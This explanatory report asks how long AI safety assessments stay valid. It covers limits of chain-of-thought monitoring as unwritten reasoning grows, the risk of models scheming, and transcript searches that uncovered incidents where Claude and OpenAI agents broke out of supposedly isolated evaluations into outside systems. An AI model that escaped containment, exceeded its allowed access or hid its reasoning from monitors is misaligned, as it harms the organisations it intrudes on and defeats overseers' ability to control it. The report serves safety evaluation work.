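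If a harmful plan would take a person much longer than three minutes to work out, a model probably has to write at least some of it down. But that limit is rising, so an assurance that depends on reading the model's reasoning is valid only for a limited time. The table uses the margin formula to show how long the unwritten horizon would take to reach several lengths.

| Human time needed to work out the plan | Wait if the horizon doubles yearly | Wait if it doubles every 7 months |
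|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 2.3 years | 1.4 years |
| 1 hour | 4.3 years | 2.5 years |
| 8 hours | 7.3 years | 4.3 years |

These waits start from GPT-5.5, and newer models may already be further along. They also assume steady growth, but a new kind of model that does most of its reasoning internally could make the safeguard much less useful as soon as developers adopt it.

Ordinary time horizons now grow about tenfold a year, while the horizon for unwritten reasoning only doubles. This is somewhat reassuring, because most of the long tasks that agents have recently become able to do still seem to require writing, which gives monitors plenty to read. But it doesn't rule out harm that needs little planning. An agent already writing a program might need only a moment's unwritten reasoning to put a flaw in it.

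The paper also warns that models that reason at length without writing anything down might drift further from human patterns of thought. Their reasoning would then be harder to understand, and they might be more likely to scheme, that is, to hide their real aims from their developers.

### Can better models keep assessments current?

More capable models can also help people test and defend against such models. Evaluators can recheck old assessments by using a new model to search past records for problems they missed. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes such a search, which followed the discovery that Claude models had broken into other organisations' real systems during cybersecurity evaluations. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a mistake in the set-up had connected them to the internet.

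Anthropic scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, then had Claude review the 9.2 million that the first scan flagged. A person spending one minute on each flagged transcript would have needed about 77 working years. The search found the four incidents that Anthropic already knew about and no others of similar or greater severity.

An earlier AI search of about 141,000 transcripts found three incidents. Anthropic noticed only in August, while collecting material for METR, that the search had missed a group of transcripts that also involved internet access. One of them recorded a fourth incident, from January, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic therefore didn't know about this relevant failure when it published its Risk Report in February.

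OpenAI, like Anthropic, has had a test environment fail to contain its agents. In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a supposedly isolated evaluation broke into Hugging Face, an outside platform for sharing AI models. An assessment that counts isolation as a safeguard has to be redone after a failure like this, even if the model hasn't changed.

Better models will extend the life of an assessment only if defenders use them and if testing and monitoring improve at least as fast as the ability to evade them. A company that starts running a new model three months before it updates its monitors takes on the extra risk before it gets better monitoring. If one Claude model checks another, both may overlook the same things.

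A stronger objection to the staleness calculation is that a model's potential for harm does not necessarily grow with the length of the tasks it can complete. Mythos 5.1 came out about twelve weeks after Mythos 5, long enough for the leading horizon to grow 1.7-fold at the latest rate. Yet the biology experts who tested both models rated the newer one as equally helpful or less helpful. On a virology test with text and images, Mythos 5.1 scored 0.58 and Mythos 5 scored 0.59.

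But people working with a model may gain abilities that neither has alone. Anthropic reports an exercise in which teams of biologists and AI specialists used Mythos 5.1 to plan a defence against an engineered crop disease. Teams with plant disease specialists scored slightly higher than teams of general microbiologists, but the graders could not reliably tell the two groups' work apart. Seven of the nine participants who gave a rating thought the task would have been impossible without the model.

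Growth in the time horizon is therefore a reason to repeat a safety test, but it can't predict the result. The test may also need replacing. Anthropic plans to retire a test of whether models can design DNA fragments that evade screening by DNA synthesis companies, because it increasingly doubts that a high score means the designs would work in a laboratory.
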